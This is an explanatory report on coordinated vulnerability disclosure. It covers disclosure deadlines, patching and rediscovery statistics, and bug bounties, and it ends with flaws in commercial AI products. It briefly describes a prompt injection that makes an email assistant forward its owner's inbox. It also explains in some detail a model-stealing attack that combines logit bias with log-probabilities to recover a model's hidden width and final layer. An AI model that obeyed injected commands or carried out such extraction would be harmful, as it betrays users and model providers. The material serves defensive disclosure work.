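# Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure and Shared Work on AI Security

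## How a reported flaw becomes a fix

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use to break a system's security. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds one in a product tells the developer privately and publishes the details only after a fix exists or an agreed deadline has passed. Software companies and independent researchers developed this practice over several decades, often while arguing about it. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, one of the oldest institutions in the field, has coordinated disclosures since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

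Companies that sell AI systems now receive reports about their chatbots and agents and try to handle them in much the same way. AI models also now find many bugs in ordinary software. Both changes strain a procedure that took shape when people found bugs slowly and each bug had a specific location in the code.

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* reduces the process to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do with this knowledge, and who else needs to know, and when? The process ends when no one has anything left to do or anyone left to tell.

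### One bug, from discovery to repair

Tintype is an imaginary free library, maintained by two volunteers, that other programs use to open image files. Each file starts with a header giving the picture's width and height, and Tintype sets aside memory to match. A researcher notices that Tintype never compares the header with the picture's actual size. If the header understates the size, Tintype writes past the end of that memory, and a skilled attacker can shape the overflow so that merely opening the file runs the attacker's code on the victim's computer.

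The researcher first has to find someone to tell. Big vendors publish a security address, while Tintype has only a web page and two names. The researcher privately sends a report to one of the maintainers, the people who look after a project and decide which fixes go in. The report includes the affected version, an explanation and a sample file that triggers the crash. The address may be dead, or the message may look like spam. If the software belongs to a company, the reply may come from a lawyer, a risk that safe harbor promises try to remove.

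The maintainer then acknowledges the report, ideally within days, and discusses dates with the researcher. If nobody answers, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which may have better contacts. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, from January 2027 the company will aim to take a finding to an outside coordinator if the maintainer has not responded within 15 days, and the countdown to publication continues. The US government set up its own coordinator in 2026, a clearinghouse named Gold Eagle. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it takes in reports of flaws found by AI, checks them and removes duplicates.

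The maintainer then triages the report, checking whether it is real, how serious it is and who should handle it. For Tintype this takes an evening, in which the maintainer opens the sample file, watches the crash and works out whether a picture on a website could trigger it too. Triage takes time even when the report leads nowhere. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* describes maintainers on the Linux kernel's private security list sorting duplicates and pointing reporters to fixes merged weeks earlier.

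Writing the fix may be the easy part. Tintype needs one extra check on the header, and tests to check that valid pictures still open. The researcher helps by attacking the repaired version. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used products, reports several occasions when a first patch was incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability.

The maintainers cannot publish yet, because several Linux distributions and an office suite ship Tintype inside their own products. They tell the developers of those products about the flaw in confidence and set a release date. Until then everyone is under embargo, an agreed period of secrecy while fixes are prepared. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely with every added party and every extra week, and the mailing lists that serve Linux distributors have a 14-day limit on embargoes. Because Tintype is open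 source, its maintainers also keep the repair out of their public repository until release day. Project Zero regards a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to disclosure, even when nobody labels it a security fix, since attackers read code changes.

During the embargo, someone also requests a CVE identifier, the public catalogue number for a known vulnerability. It consists of a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2020-1027, a flaw in Windows. Authorized bodies, many of them vendors, assign the numbers, which do not indicate severity. The identifier lets a distribution's notice, a hospital's inventory software and a news story all refer to the same bug. Without it, an administrator who reads three differently worded warnings cannot easily tell whether they describe one problem or three.

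On day 38 the maintainers release a new version and publish an advisory that describes the bug, lists the affected versions and tells people to update. CERT/CC warns that users are far less likely to install a silent fix, one that the release notes don't mention, because knowing about a vulnerability often prompts them to update.

Nobody controls when a fix gets installed. A photo app whose developer copied Tintype's code years ago stays vulnerable until that developer ships an update, and an abandoned app stays vulnerable permanently. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming available and users installing it, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* explains. It is dangerous because attackers can compare the old and new versions to locate the bug, then exploit it against users who have not updated. Language models now turn patches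 into working exploits in minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

### The case for silence and the case for full disclosure

The researcher could have told no one. Eric Rescorla made the most careful argument for this in 2004, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*. Call the cost of break-ins after a bug becomes public C_pub, and the cost of break-ins while a small group of attackers exploits it in secret C_priv. A finder who discloses brings on C_pub for certain, because some users will not have patched. A finder who keeps quiet brings on nothing, unless an attacker later discovers the same bug, in which case the world pays both costs. If p is the probability of that rediscovery, disclosure lowers the expected cost only when

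p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret exploitation does a quarter of the damage of the wave of attacks after public disclosure, the chance that someone else rediscovers the flaw (p) has to exceed 80 percent for disclosure to reduce the expected damage. Rescorla chose assumptions that favored disclosure, such as treating every rediscoverer as an attacker, and still could not find data showing that the effort spent on finding bugs made products measurably safer.

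The weak point in Rescorla's analysis is p, the rate of rediscovery. When a correspondent on a cryptography mailing list objected that researchers constantly find the same bugs, Rescorla granted that the rate was an open question. He also left out any pressure that publicity puts on vendors to write better software, saying there were no good data on it.

The case against coordinated disclosure rests on the pressure that publication puts on vendors. Full disclosure means publishing everything at once, sometimes without warning the vendor. The security writer Bruce Schneier defended it on economic grounds in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007). He argued that users suffer most of the harm from a vulnerability, so vendors see it mainly as a public-relations problem and fix it when that problem becomes acute. In his account, companies ignored bugs that researchers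 reported privately and dismissed bugs announced without details as theoretical. They released patches once researchers published everything. On this view, private reporting works only because researchers can threaten to publish.

Schneier conceded that attackers learn of the bug when everyone else does. For Tintype, that would have meant weeks in which any picture could be used in an attack and no update existed. Some open-source projects accept this risk and handle security bugs in the open. CERT/CC notes in *Disclosure Choices* that this lets more people examine both the bug and the proposed fix.

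Schneier and Rescorla disagree more about facts than values, specifically how often attackers find the same bugs as researchers and whether vendors fix bugs the public doesn't know about. Coordinated disclosure with a deadline relies on the assumption that attackers rediscover bugs too often for indefinite secrecy to be safe, but slowly enough that vendors can keep them secret for a short time.

### Why ninety days

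Project Zero made 90 days the customary length of time to keep a reported flaw secret. Its researchers had previously let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade. (Project Zero calls only that arrangement "coordinated vulnerability disclosure"; this report uses the term more broadly.) Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. A fixed deadline gave vendors a reason to hurry, and most have since met it. The number was a judgment call. Google (2015) called 90 days a "middle-of-the-road" choice when it extended the rule from Project Zero to the rest of the company, and pointed out that sophisticated attackers often already know about bugs in high-profile products.

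From 2021, Google Project Zero followed a "90+30" rule. If a vendor patched a flaw within 90 days, Project Zero published the technical details 30 days after the patch, which gave users time to update. In an example from its *90+30 policy*, a flaw patched on day 47 had its details published on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90, Project Zero published the details that day. Vendors could ask for 14 days' grace, which was introduced after cases such as a monthly update due two days after the deadline.

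Project Zero defended publishing unfixed bugs by arguing that an attack usually needs a chain of several bugs, and that anyone able to build the rest of the chain could probably find another bug to use. That argument relied on exploits being hard to build. By November 2026 Project Zero was treating the time from patch to exploit as roughly zero, and it concluded that bugs should be kept secret for less time. It now publishes details 90 days after the report, fixed or not, with no extra month. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), vendors will get 60 days from February 2, 2027, and half that from January 3, 2028. The cuts come in stages because vendors had warned that a sudden switch would expose unfixed bugs to attackers.

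For bugs reported from January 1, 2027, Anthropic will move to patch deadlines of 30 days for critical and high-severity bugs and 45 days for the rest. Its reason, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, is that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. In Rescorla's terms, p, the probability of rediscovery, has gone up. The Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) described different groups reporting the same bug within the few days it takes to merge a fix. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page now tells reporters to treat any bug they found with AI help as public.

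Some object to dropping the embargo. In the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Dahlman (2026) distinguished a bug that a small model finds on a desktop computer from one that costs a company tens of thousands of dollars in computing to find. Dahlman added that dropping the embargo gets no fixes written and only interrupts the people who write them. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) set no default disclosure deadline because harder bugs may need longer collaboration.

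GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, cut its disclosure deadline from 90 to 30 days in August 2026. Linuxiac's *GNOME Cuts Security Disclosure Deadline From 90 to 30 Days* reported that GNOME's security coordinator, Michael Catanzaro, had noticed that maintainers either fix a bug within one to three weeks or do not fix it within the 90 days at all. If that holds elsewhere, the last two months of a 90-day embargo protect hardly anyone. But a shorter deadline does not provide the people needed to meet it, and Catanzaro was also giving up the job from November with no successor in place.

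### Where AI systems depart from software

Reports about AI systems cover more than vulnerabilities. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as any conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of a written or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A health chatbot that tells a parent to give ten times the right dose of a children's medicine has a flaw, even if nobody attacked it. An email assistant has a vulnerability if commands hidden in an incoming message can make it forward its owner's inbox to the sender, an attack known as prompt injection. The vulnerability exists from the day the product ships, whether or not anyone exploits it. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has already happened, such as a thief using that attack to obtain a company's payroll records.

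The words matter because they determine where a report goes. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excluded red teaming of its models (deliberately attacking them to improve them) from its security program. Reports of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse, went to a separate address.

Once a report about a model arrives, the Tintype procedure fits badly in four places.

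*Behavior is statistical.* The false header crashes Tintype every time, but a chatbot's output depends partly on chance. A jailbreak may work on one attempt in a hundred, and a triager who tries it 50 times has about a 60 percent chance of never seeing it work. A fix may also be only partial. If it cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 40 percent to 2 percent, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

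*One flaw can affect many companies' models.* Tintype's maintainers can look up which products include their code, but models from rival companies may be vulnerable to the same jailbreak without sharing any code. Longpre and colleagues call these universal flaws and point out that companies do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to write to each developer separately, without a list of who is affected.

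Retraining may not remove the flaw. A trained model has no faulty line of code to correct. Developers can train it further on examples of the bad behavior or put a filter in front of it, but a reworded request may still succeed, and the behavior may return in the next model. Too strong a correction can also make the model refuse harmless requests.

*Developers often make the fix on their own servers.* CERT/CC notes that a cloud provider can be both the vendor who writes a fix and the deployer who installs it. This protects users sooner than software they must update themselves, because there is no delay between a fix's release and its installation. But it also removes the usual reason to publish an advisory. Outsiders have no old and new versions to compare, people already harmed by the flaw may never hear of it, and competitors with the same weakness don't learn about it. When anyone can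 download a model, the developer cannot fix the copies people already have.

### Reporting, repairing, co-designing

Some outsiders only report a flaw, as when the researcher sends Tintype's maintainers the sample file and waits. Others also help fix it. Project Zero often suggests a patch and works with maintainers on difficult ones, and Anthropic promises to attach a candidate patch when it has one and to help turn it into a finished fix. Helping to repair an AI model is harder because an outsider usually cannot see the training process, and so can test a repair but not write it.

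Co-design means that outsiders help decide how a system, its safeguards or its reporting rules work. For example, while developing the FLARE-AI reporting form, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations and had security researchers try the form on real flaws they had found earlier. Companies can also influence the people who find flaws, as when vendors' objections slowed Project Zero's disclosure schedule. Being consulted gives people less power than having a vote, and announcements about "collaboration" can easily obscure that difference.

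Five questions make it possible to compare cases as unlike as a memory bug and a jailbreak:

- Did someone report the flaw to a party able to act on it?
- Did that party fix it, and how completely?
- Were users protected, whether by installing an update or by a change on the developer's servers?
- Did others who might have the same flaw learn of it?
- Who decided what counted as a flaw, when to publish and when the matter was closed?

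The answers can differ within a single case. Tintype's maintainers fixed their library on day 38, while users of the old photo app remained exposed. A chatbot company can protect all its users in an afternoon without telling any other company. The last question, who sets the date, is the easiest to skip because the answer looks obvious in the Tintype case, where the researcher and two volunteers agreed on a date by email. If Project Zero reported the same bug in 2028, Google would have set the date before the maintainers opened the message.

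## What the software record shows

A finder who sets the publication date assumes that a deadline makes vendors work faster and that this benefit to users outweighs the help the published details give attackers. Researchers have tested parts of these assumptions since the early 2000s. Their data come mostly from browsers and operating systems and mostly predate AI bug-finding, so the results are most useful as a baseline.

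### Publicity and patch speed

Schneier's case for publishing depends on vendors moving faster once the public knows about a flaw. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that collected security reports. Disclosure made vendors 137 percent more likely to patch, and publishing a flaw at once brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Open-source projects patched faster than closed-source companies, and vendors of both kinds patched severe flaws sooner. Vendors were slower to patch flaws that had not gone through CERT/CC, perhaps because its staff had better contacts and sent a useful analysis with the report. The final version of the paper is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010).

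Rescorla left this effect out for lack of data. It is large, but less certain than it looks. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, re-plotted the team's records for 2001 to 2003 as survival curves, which show the share of flaws still unpatched after a given number of days. The raw curves did not fit the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. Both results can hold if the flaws that went public early were ones that vendors fix slowly anyway, for instance because a finder published only after the vendor had ignored a private report. A regression can adjust for recorded differences, such as severity, but not for a vendor's indifference. Public databases also omit flaws that finders reported privately and nobody published, so the slowest private cases may be missing.

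Project Zero gives every vendor the same deadline, which makes its figures easier to compare. Schoen (2022), writing for the team, counted 376 flaws that it reported from 2019 to 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 and declined to fix 14, while 11 remained open. The average fix took 61 days. Vendors delivered 84 percent of the fixes by day 90 and another 10 percent during the 14-day grace period. The Linux kernel developers needed 25 days on average, Google 44, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. Oracle averaged 109, but on only seven bugs. Schoen suspected that Microsoft's monthly release day explained much of its delay.

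The average time to fix a bug fell from 67 days in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021, which Schoen presented as a promising trend. Between 2019 and 2021, Apple improved only from 71 days to 64 and Microsoft from 85 to 76, while Google slowed from 49 to 53. A mixed group of about forty other companies and projects went from 63 days to 29, though Schoen allowed that Project Zero might simply have picked different targets there. Applying the 2021 speeds to the 2019 mix of vendors gives an average of 53 days, so a shift in bugs among the large vendors does not explain the fall. But about two thirds of the fall comes from the mixed group. The averages also exclude unfixed bugs, eight of which had already passed their deadline.

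By July 2025 Google Project Zero had recorded 2,131 flaws under its 90-day deadline and had published only 95 of them without a patch, so it counted vendors as meeting the deadline in 95.5 percent of cases. That rate includes fixes made during a 14-day grace period, which began in February 2015. Since then, vendors have fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and 238 more during the grace period. Without the grace period, 15 percent would have missed the deadline. Before it existed, 17 percent of flaws (35 of 204) went public unfixed. Vendors may aim for day 104 when they know the extra time is available, but these figures don't show them getting much better at fixing flaws within 90 days.

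The record has no control group either. The only evidence of how fast the same vendors would have fixed the same bugs without a deadline is Project Zero's recollection that fixes used to be slower. Schoen warned that Project Zero's reports may be outliers, because vendors trust them and know that publication will follow. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those without a deadline. A deadline can get one team's bugs fixed sooner without reducing the vendor's backlog. Two examples suggest that some vendors did add capacity: one responded 40 percent faster over seven years to bugs in the same target, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates, which helps users regardless of who found the bug.

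### From a written patch to a protected user

For most products, outsiders see only the dates of the report and the release. They can see more with open-source browsers, because the developers publish code changes before shipping them. For 75 browser bugs, Schoen split the time from report to release into the days spent getting a patch into the public code and the days spent getting it to users.

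| Browser engine | Bugs | Days from report to public patch | Days from public patch to release | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 40 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 29.9 |
| Firefox | 8 | 16.6 | 21.1 | 37.8 |
| WebKit (Safari) | 27 | 11.6 | 61.1 | 72.7 |

Across the three, writing and landing the patch took about nine days, and shipping it took another 37. Four fifths of the delay therefore came after the fix was visible in the source code. This exposure lasted two months on average for WebKit, Apple's browser engine, which every iPhone browser had to use at the time. Firefox's developers hold security patches back until shortly before a release, which makes them look slow to write patches but gives them the shortest exposure of the three.

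So a secrecy deadline that ends when the vendor ships can hide the most dangerous period. In 2025, Project Zero tried to address a related delay, the time between a fix in a shared component and its arrival in products that use it. Willis (2025) explained that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the filing date and the deadline, with no technical details. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page, updated on November 3, 2026, lists reports that Apple received on October 30 with a deadline of January 28, 2027. A company that ships a component from Apple or anyone else can use such a list to see that a fix is coming and plan for it. Willis, who leads the team, pointed out in iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements* that for the end user, a flaw is fixed only once the update is on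 the device.

None of the fix-time studies tracks patches through to installation, and the available figures on installation are discouraging. SANS, a security training organization, summarized a 2026 analysis by the security company Qualys of flaws that the US government lists as known to have been exploited. The share of these flaws still open seven days after disclosure rose from 56 to 63 percent over the period Qualys studied. Most organizations took about 21 days from the start of exploitation to complete the repair. Qualys sells tools that automate this work, so it benefits from its conclusion that human effort has reached its limit, but administrators with a backlog would probably not dispute the trend.

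### What publication does to attacks

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, is the most direct test of full against limited disclosure. It uses 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for signs of attack, at 960 firms. According to Bhattacharya's summary, the alerts date from 2006 and 2007, and Mitra and Ransbotham matched them with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. They then modelled how attacks on each flaw spread from firm to firm, the risk that a firm would see its first attack on a given day, and the total number of attacks.

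In *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, an article for the LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra (2016) reported that attacks on fully disclosed flaws started sooner, spread faster and reached more firms than attacks on privately disclosed flaws. The total volume was about the same because the attacks also ended sooner. The researchers inferred that publicity also makes defenders act earlier, after which attackers move on to something else. They declined to conclude that limited disclosure is better. Full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when finders reported many vulnerabilities at once, which suggests that attackers pick moments when defenders are busy. If that still holds, it matters a good deal in a year when AI tools produce thousands of reports.

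The study cannot show how many attacks succeeded, because an alert records only an attempt. It may also overstate the difference in timing. An intrusion detection system mostly recognizes attacks by matching them to patterns, which nobody can write until the flaw is known. Early attacks on a privately reported flaw may therefore have triggered no alerts.

Patches seem to draw attackers. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure*, by Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang, found that both secret flaws and published flaws without a patch attracted fewer attacks on average than patched ones. This fits the practice of comparing old and new versions of software to locate a bug, although attackers may also prefer the widely used products that vendors choose to patch. Either way, the people most exposed are those who have not installed an available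 patch.

Cyentia's *I once called vuln researchers NVPs. Are they MVPs instead?* compared flaws whose exploits (working attack code) appeared before the patch with flaws that were patched first. Exploitation began 47 days earlier on average when the exploit came first. Over a 15-month window, attackers had the advantage for twelve months when the exploit came first, and defenders had it for about eight when the patch did. This is some of the better evidence for keeping flaws private until a fix exists, though attackers and researchers may write early exploits mainly for the flaws that are easiest to attack, which could explain part of the difference.

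Private reporting works even better when somebody pays for it. In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey examined two years of security alerts for flaws that came through paid private channels. They found that exploits spread less widely, the risk of exploitation was lower and there were fewer attempts, although critics had worried that buying flaws would leak information. Buyers choose which flaws to buy, so these flaws may have differed from the start. Rescorla's model treats the cost of public attacks as a fixed number, C_pub, but these studies suggest that it depends on how a flaw is disclosed.

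### What bounties buy

A bug bounty is a program that pays outsiders for valid reports. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared the Chrome and Firefox programs over three years. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome bounties, or roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 Firefox bounties, or roughly $3,000 each. The outsiders accounted for 28 percent of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24 percent of those in Firefox's.

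Mozilla offered a fixed bounty, while Google offered low typical payouts with a chance of a very large one and got more than twice as many reports for about the same money. Firefox had more critical flaws, which Finifter and colleagues attributed to the browser's architecture, and this complicates the comparison. Most people who received a reward received only one, and bounty hunting usually paid less than a full-time job.

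Network Computing reported that rewards cost $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox. The researchers put a browser security developer at about $500 a day, so each program cost about as much as one employee. They estimated that a bounty program was between two and 100 times as cost-effective as hiring. These figures leave out the staff who read, reproduce and answer the reports, including the worthless ones, which mattered less in 2013 than it does now. In 2026 Google cut its standard Chrome rewards because AI tools make detailed but low-value reports easy to write, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026).

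Bounty programs also usually find fewer bugs as they age. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examined the dated rewards of 35 public programs on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many organizations. Discoveries peaked within weeks of a program's launch and then declined roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a program finds about 40 percent as many bugs in its tenth week as in its first, and about 20 percent as many after a year. Among the exceptions, Twitter's program produced bugs at an almost constant rate, and that of the Russian social network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

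Maillart and colleagues offered an economic explanation. In their model, each bug a researcher finds in a program multiplies the chance of finding another by a constant β, which is less than one, while the reward may grow by a factor Λ. The expected payoff is the chance times the reward. If β were 0.7 and Λ were 1.2, for example, the expected payoff of each bug would be 0.84 of the last, and a sensible researcher would soon leave for a new program with easy bugs still in it. In the data, the chance did fall faster than the reward rose. The total number of bugs found also grew faster than the number of researchers, which the team took as support for an older theory that each tester brings a different way of looking. They advised rotating people between programs.

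A company could easily misread a drop in vulnerability reports. The software may have become safer, or the researchers may have gone elsewhere, and the number of reports would fall either way. The sample is also incomplete, because 45 other public programs published no detailed rewards and HackerOne did not say how many private programs existed.

*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), by Eyal Gal-Or, Muhammad Zia Hydari and Rahul Telang, uses a game theory model in which vendors, friendly hackers and criminals each act in their own interest. In the model, a vendor with a bounty program earns more and releases its software earlier, with more flaws still in it, because it can count on outsiders to find some of them. The model doesn't establish whether real vendors do this, and the effect would not show up in any of the counts of paid bugs. If a product shipped with more flaws and outsiders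 fixed more of them, the higher count would make the bounty program look successful.

The value of a bounty report depends on whether an attacker would have found the flaw before the company did, which payment records don't show. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), Atefi and colleagues studied flaws in Chromium (the open-source base of Chrome) and Firefox, using the probability of rediscovery to estimate how hard each one was to find. They concluded that finding and patching flaws does make attackers' work harder.

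### How often two people find the same flaw

The probability of rediscovery is also the term p in Rescorla's inequality, and it determines how risky an embargo is. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND estimated it in 2017 from a private collection of about 200 exploits for flaws unknown to vendors. After a year, outsiders had found and published about 5.7 percent of the flaws.

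An annual rate converts into the risk of an embargo if one assumes that a second finder is equally likely to turn up on any day, whatever has happened before. Let r be the rate per day. The chance that nobody turns up in T days is then e^(−rT), and the chance that somebody does is

1 − e^(−rT).

For RAND's figure, r is −ln(1 − 0.057) / 365, or about 0.00016 a day. Over 90 days the exponent is 0.0145 and the chance of rediscovery is 1.4 percent. On that estimate, 90 days of silence carries little risk, since someone else would find about one in 70 flaws under embargo.

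*Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, found that a second party had independently discovered 12.7 percent of the more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in its dataset, compared with earlier estimates of 1 to 9 percent. The figure was 10.8 percent for Chrome between 2009 and 2017 and 21.9 percent for Android between 2016 and 2017. If these are treated as yearly rates, which is only an approximation, the 90-day rate is about 3 percent for the whole dataset and 6 percent for Android.

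The two teams studied different populations of flaws. RAND's exploits came from people who had good reason to prefer flaws that others would miss, and its researchers could compare them only with flaws that someone later made public. Chrome and Android attract many bounty hunters, who search the same code with similar tools and report what they find. Neither method detects a second finder who keeps the flaw secret.

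The assumption of a constant rate is less reliable than either estimate. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of all rediscovery fell within the first month. At least 13 percent of Android flaws were therefore rediscovered within a month, while the constant-rate formula gives 2 percent. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, by Atefi and colleagues, also tests whether rediscovery is memoryless, as the formula requires, or clusters in time.

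If most second finders arrive in the first month, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 avoids fewer than 40 percent of rediscoveries. But some of this clustering may occur only because Chrome ships its fixes in about 30 days, leaving little to rediscover after that. People might have kept finding a flaw that stayed open for a year.

In Rescorla's inequality, p takes about 27 years to reach the earlier example's 80 percent threshold at RAND's rate, and about 12 years at 12.7 percent a year. Very little software stays in use that long unchanged, so these numbers support Rescorla's suspicion of bug-hunting more than most security researchers would like. The argument still leaves out the pressure on vendors that Arora and colleagues measured, and the reduced harm from attacks when a vulnerability is disclosed together with a patch.

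### Eleven reporters in six weeks

In April 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw in an online store that let anyone complete a purchase for zero dollars. The vendor replied that ten people had reported it in the previous six weeks. According to The Decoder, Anand presented this as evidence that, because of language models, people who find a bug can no longer expect to be the only ones who know about it.

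Ten further reports in 42 days is a rate of 0.24 a day. At that rate, the formula gives an 81 percent chance that someone else finds the flaw within a week. The table again uses the figures from *Vulnerability Rediscovery* as yearly rates.

| Source of the rate | Within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's private exploits | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| *Vulnerability Rediscovery*, all products | 0.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
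| *Vulnerability Rediscovery*, Android | 0.5% | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Anand's flaw | 81% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

Anand's rate is about 1,500 times RAND's and would reach Rescorla's threshold of 80 percent in less than seven days. Treating Anand's rate as the new general rate would be a mistake, for several reasons mostly unrelated to whether Anand is right about the trend.

Publicized cases of duplicate discovery tend to be extreme, because people write about a bug with eleven reporters and rarely about a bug with one. Even without this selection, duplicates look more common in a survey of reporters than in a list of bugs, because a bug with many finders is counted once for each of them. For example, if 990 of 1,000 bugs have one finder each and the other ten have eleven each, only 1 percent of the bugs have multiple finders, but 10 percent of the reports (110 of 1,100) concern those bugs.

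The flaw was also likely to draw many searchers, because a store that lets customers pay nothing is an attractive target, the fault is easy to exploit, and anyone with a browser can look for it. An obscure memory error in an image library like Tintype draws fewer people. Applying the formula to the average rate for such different flaws gives the wrong answer. Suppose one flaw in 100 has Anand's rate and the rest have RAND's. The true chance that someone else will find a randomly chosen flaw within 90 days is then about 2.4 percent. The formula gives 20 percent, because averaging treats the people searching for one flaw as if they were spread across all 100.

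The eleven may not have been independent either. Anand quoted a member of a triage team who described waves of nearly identical reports within days of someone finding a flaw with an AI tool. If many people run the same model on the same target, their finds are closer to one repeated discovery than to separate ones. This doesn't make users much safer, since a criminal can run the model too. But it means that the number of reports on one bug is weak evidence of how likely people are to rediscover a bug the tool misses.

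The figures in the table are also biased in the other direction, because they count only people who reported a flaw or whose discovery became public. Anand asked how many others had found the store's flaw and kept quiet, and no dataset of reports can show that. Project Zero has the same difficulty. It says that attackers find the flaws it reports often enough to affect its policy, but that it can't know for sure in any given case.

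The other evidence from 2026 is suggestive but also hard to turn into a rate. Kroah-Hartman and Torvalds both described kernel developers receiving reports of the same bugs from different people within days. Their accounts describe a busy mailing list, where the annoying cases stand out. To update the 2017 estimates, a project would have to publish its duplicates as a share of all valid reports, with dates, and separate the bugs that AI tools found from the rest. Until then, the safest reading is that p has risen steeply for flaws that current models find easily, and that nobody has measured how much it has risen for other flaws.

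For easy-to-find flaws, the choice between a 90-day and a 30-day deadline may matter less than the dispute over deadlines suggests, because duplicate reports arrive within days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy and Google's policy both shorten the deadline to seven days when attackers are exploiting a flaw, but someone has to notice the exploitation first. At Anand's rate, there would be a four-in-five chance that somebody else had found the bug by the end of even a seven-day embargo.

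## Three flaws in commercial AI products

Users of the browsers and operating systems in those studies had to install each fix themselves. But a commercial AI product may run entirely on the developer's servers, as a chatbot does, or partly on the customer's computer, as a coding agent does. Where the code runs determines who has to act when someone reports a flaw. Companies have also used it to decide whether to tell the public about the flaw.

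### One layer of a language model

In late 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and three universities found that they could copy part of a commercial language model just by sending it queries. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes the attack, which worked on OpenAI's models and Google's PaLM-2.

A language model chooses its next token (a word or a piece of one) by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. In the last step it multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix W, which has one row per token:

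scores = W × internal state.

The vocabulary is far larger than h. GPT-4 had about 100,000 tokens, while h was between 4,096 and 8,192 in Meta's open LLaMA models. Each list of scores is therefore long, but every list a model can produce lies in a space of only h dimensions. Someone who collects more than h lists from random prompts can find h by counting how many are linearly independent, because that count stops rising at h. On an open model where h was 2,048, the method came within one or two of the right answer. Companies were keeping h, the model's width, secret. The same calculation recovers W, up to a linear transformation.

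Commercial interfaces did not return complete lists of scores. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities, which are a rescaled form of the scores, for only the five likeliest tokens. It also let users add a bias that made chosen tokens more or less likely. The researchers used the bias to move four tokens at a time into the top five alongside a fixed reference token, then recorded the log-probabilities and subtracted the bias. They repeated this across the vocabulary to rebuild the whole list. The attack was cheap because the interface offered both features together.

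Copying the entire last layer cost $4 for OpenAI's small model ada and $12 for a related model, babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind much of ChatGPT, the team found only the width, which cost $200 and $800. It estimated that copying the whole layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so, to keep the weights secure. OpenAI gave permission before the extraction and confirmed that the widths were correct. The team withheld the GPT-3.5 widths at OpenAI's request, then deleted the data.

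According to the team's blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers notified every service they knew to be vulnerable in December 2023. They also notified several popular services that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. Google changed its interface after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI changed its own on March 3, 2024. The paper came out that month.

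Both companies limited queries that combine the bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack more expensive but still possible. Carlini and colleagues estimated that having both features cuts the attack's cost about tenfold. Their best method without log-probabilities needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 with them. Removing the bias setting would have been a stronger fix, but customers use it for legitimate purposes such as forcing output into a fixed format. Anthropic had never offered the setting, so its models were not vulnerable to this attack.

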